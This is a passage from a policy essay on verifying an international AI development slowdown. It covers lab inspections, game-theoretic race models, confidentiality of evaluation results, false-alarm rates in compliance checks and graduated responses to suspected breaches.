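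Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, propose a more intrusive version in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. Inspectors could walk through offices and data centres, question employees, and read but not change internal messages, code and computing records. Most AI companies already log their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read these records. They could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and have AI agents search the rest. This access would also let them check limits on reinforcement learning, which they could not do by measuring perplexity.

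Choussat and Khoja would look for projects that a company had kept off its books by comparing its declared chips with chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use. They expect unapproved training runs to be extremely difficult to hide, but nobody has tested this at a company that was trying to hide one, and Ajinomoto hid lysine sales from its cartel's auditors. They answer the objection about trade secrets by saying that foreign governments can steal those secrets anyway. This may be true of China and the United States, but it would not reassure a company worried about a domestic competitor.

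### Who should see the results

Developers have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep detailed results from one another. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger increases when the teams know more about one another's capabilities.

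In the simplest case, two teams each care only about winning safely themselves. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and 1 and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the higher value of skill minus s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

1. If neither team knows how skilled it or its rival is, each chooses s = ½. More precaution would cost too much in lost chances of winning, and less would make winning too dangerous. The risk of disaster is 50%.
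2. If both know both skill levels, the weaker team can threaten to drop every precaution. The stronger team can then afford only as much precaution as its lead, so a lead of 0.1 means s = 0.1.
3. The average lead between two such random numbers is one third, so the average risk rises to about 67%.

Knowing a rival's progress makes the race safer only when one team is more than 0.5 ahead, which happens a quarter of the time. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, who modelled technology races between states, also found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

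The teams in these models have no pact, and one that enforced minimum precautions would limit the damage. But no pact will cover every precaution, and the leading AI developers are close together, which is when knowing how far along rivals are does the most harm in the example. Developers still need to know that the others have slowed down. Otherwise, as Fudenberg and Koh showed, none may be willing to stop first. An evaluator can meet both needs by telling developers whether each company has complied but not how far along it is, an arrangement that antitrust law also favours.

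Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's test losses showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. As long as each developer uses its own test text, the published curves show that progress has sped up without showing precisely who is ahead. They are therefore fairly safe to publish, and the public has a strong interest in seeing them. Scores on a common test set would rank the developers exactly, so only the evaluators should see them.

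An organisation that held such scores for every developer would be a target for theft. METR has reported two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The raw data would be safer on each developer's own machines, with evaluators taking out only their findings.

### What follows a suspected breach

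Suppose evaluators check four developers every quarter, and each check has a 5% chance of pointing to a breach that did not happen. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is:

- 1 − 0.95⁴, or about **19%**, each quarter
- 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about **56%**, each year

With three separate measures for each developer, as Kaplan's approach might require, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be above 90%. If every alarm set off a year of racing, four honest developers with one measure each would spend more than 40% of their time racing.

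The evaluators could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. They would have to cut the false-alarm rate of each check to about 0.3% to bring the yearly chance of a false accusation down to 5%. If the errors follow a bell curve and the original check caught 80% of real breaches, the stricter check would catch only about 40%.

Following each alarm with an inquiry works better. Suppose the inquiry is a second, independent check, as accurate as the first, and the evaluators accuse a developer only if both checks point to a breach. The yearly chance of a false accusation is then about 4%, and the evaluators still catch 64% of breaches. If developers cheat in one quarter out of 50, only about 25% of first alarms reflect actual breaches, but 84% of confirmed alarms do. The second check has to use different evidence, such as computing records instead of another round of tests, because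 a genuine discovery that broke no rules would raise the score both times.

The response can then grow with the evidence:

1. The evaluator privately tells the developer what set off the alarm and asks for records within days. The other developers hear nothing yet.
2. The developer stops using the suspect model, even internally, until the inquiry is over. A guilty developer then gains nothing by dragging it out.
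3. If the breach was accidental or the developer reported it first, the developer gives up the lead it gained, for instance by delaying its next training run. Cartels did something similar when they made members pay for sales above their quotas.
4. If the developer hid the breach, the evaluator publishes the finding and the government imposes a much larger penalty.
5. If the developer refuses inspection or keeps breaking the limit, the others may move up to the next ceiling, but they keep their safety tests and evaluators.

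The second step sometimes delays innocent developers, but the average delay is short. Sixteen checks a year with a 5% error rate produce an average of 0.8 false alarms. If each false alarm holds up a model for two weeks, each developer loses an average of about three days a year.

The cartel record gives some support for starting with a mild response. The sugar refiners gave an accused member a hearing before they acted, and Levenstein and Suslow's results suggest that compensation works better than retaliation. But the failure of the NRA's codes suggests that a mild first response works only if a harsher one can follow.

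The fifth step, letting the other developers rise by one ceiling, is the hardest to make credible because it increases the danger the pact exists to reduce. It at least gives them a response short of a full race, but it would not stop a developer whose lead was already decisive. The evaluators would therefore have to complete the earlier steps within weeks, which they could do only if the contracts gave them access for a fixed term that the developer could not cut short once an inquiry had begun.
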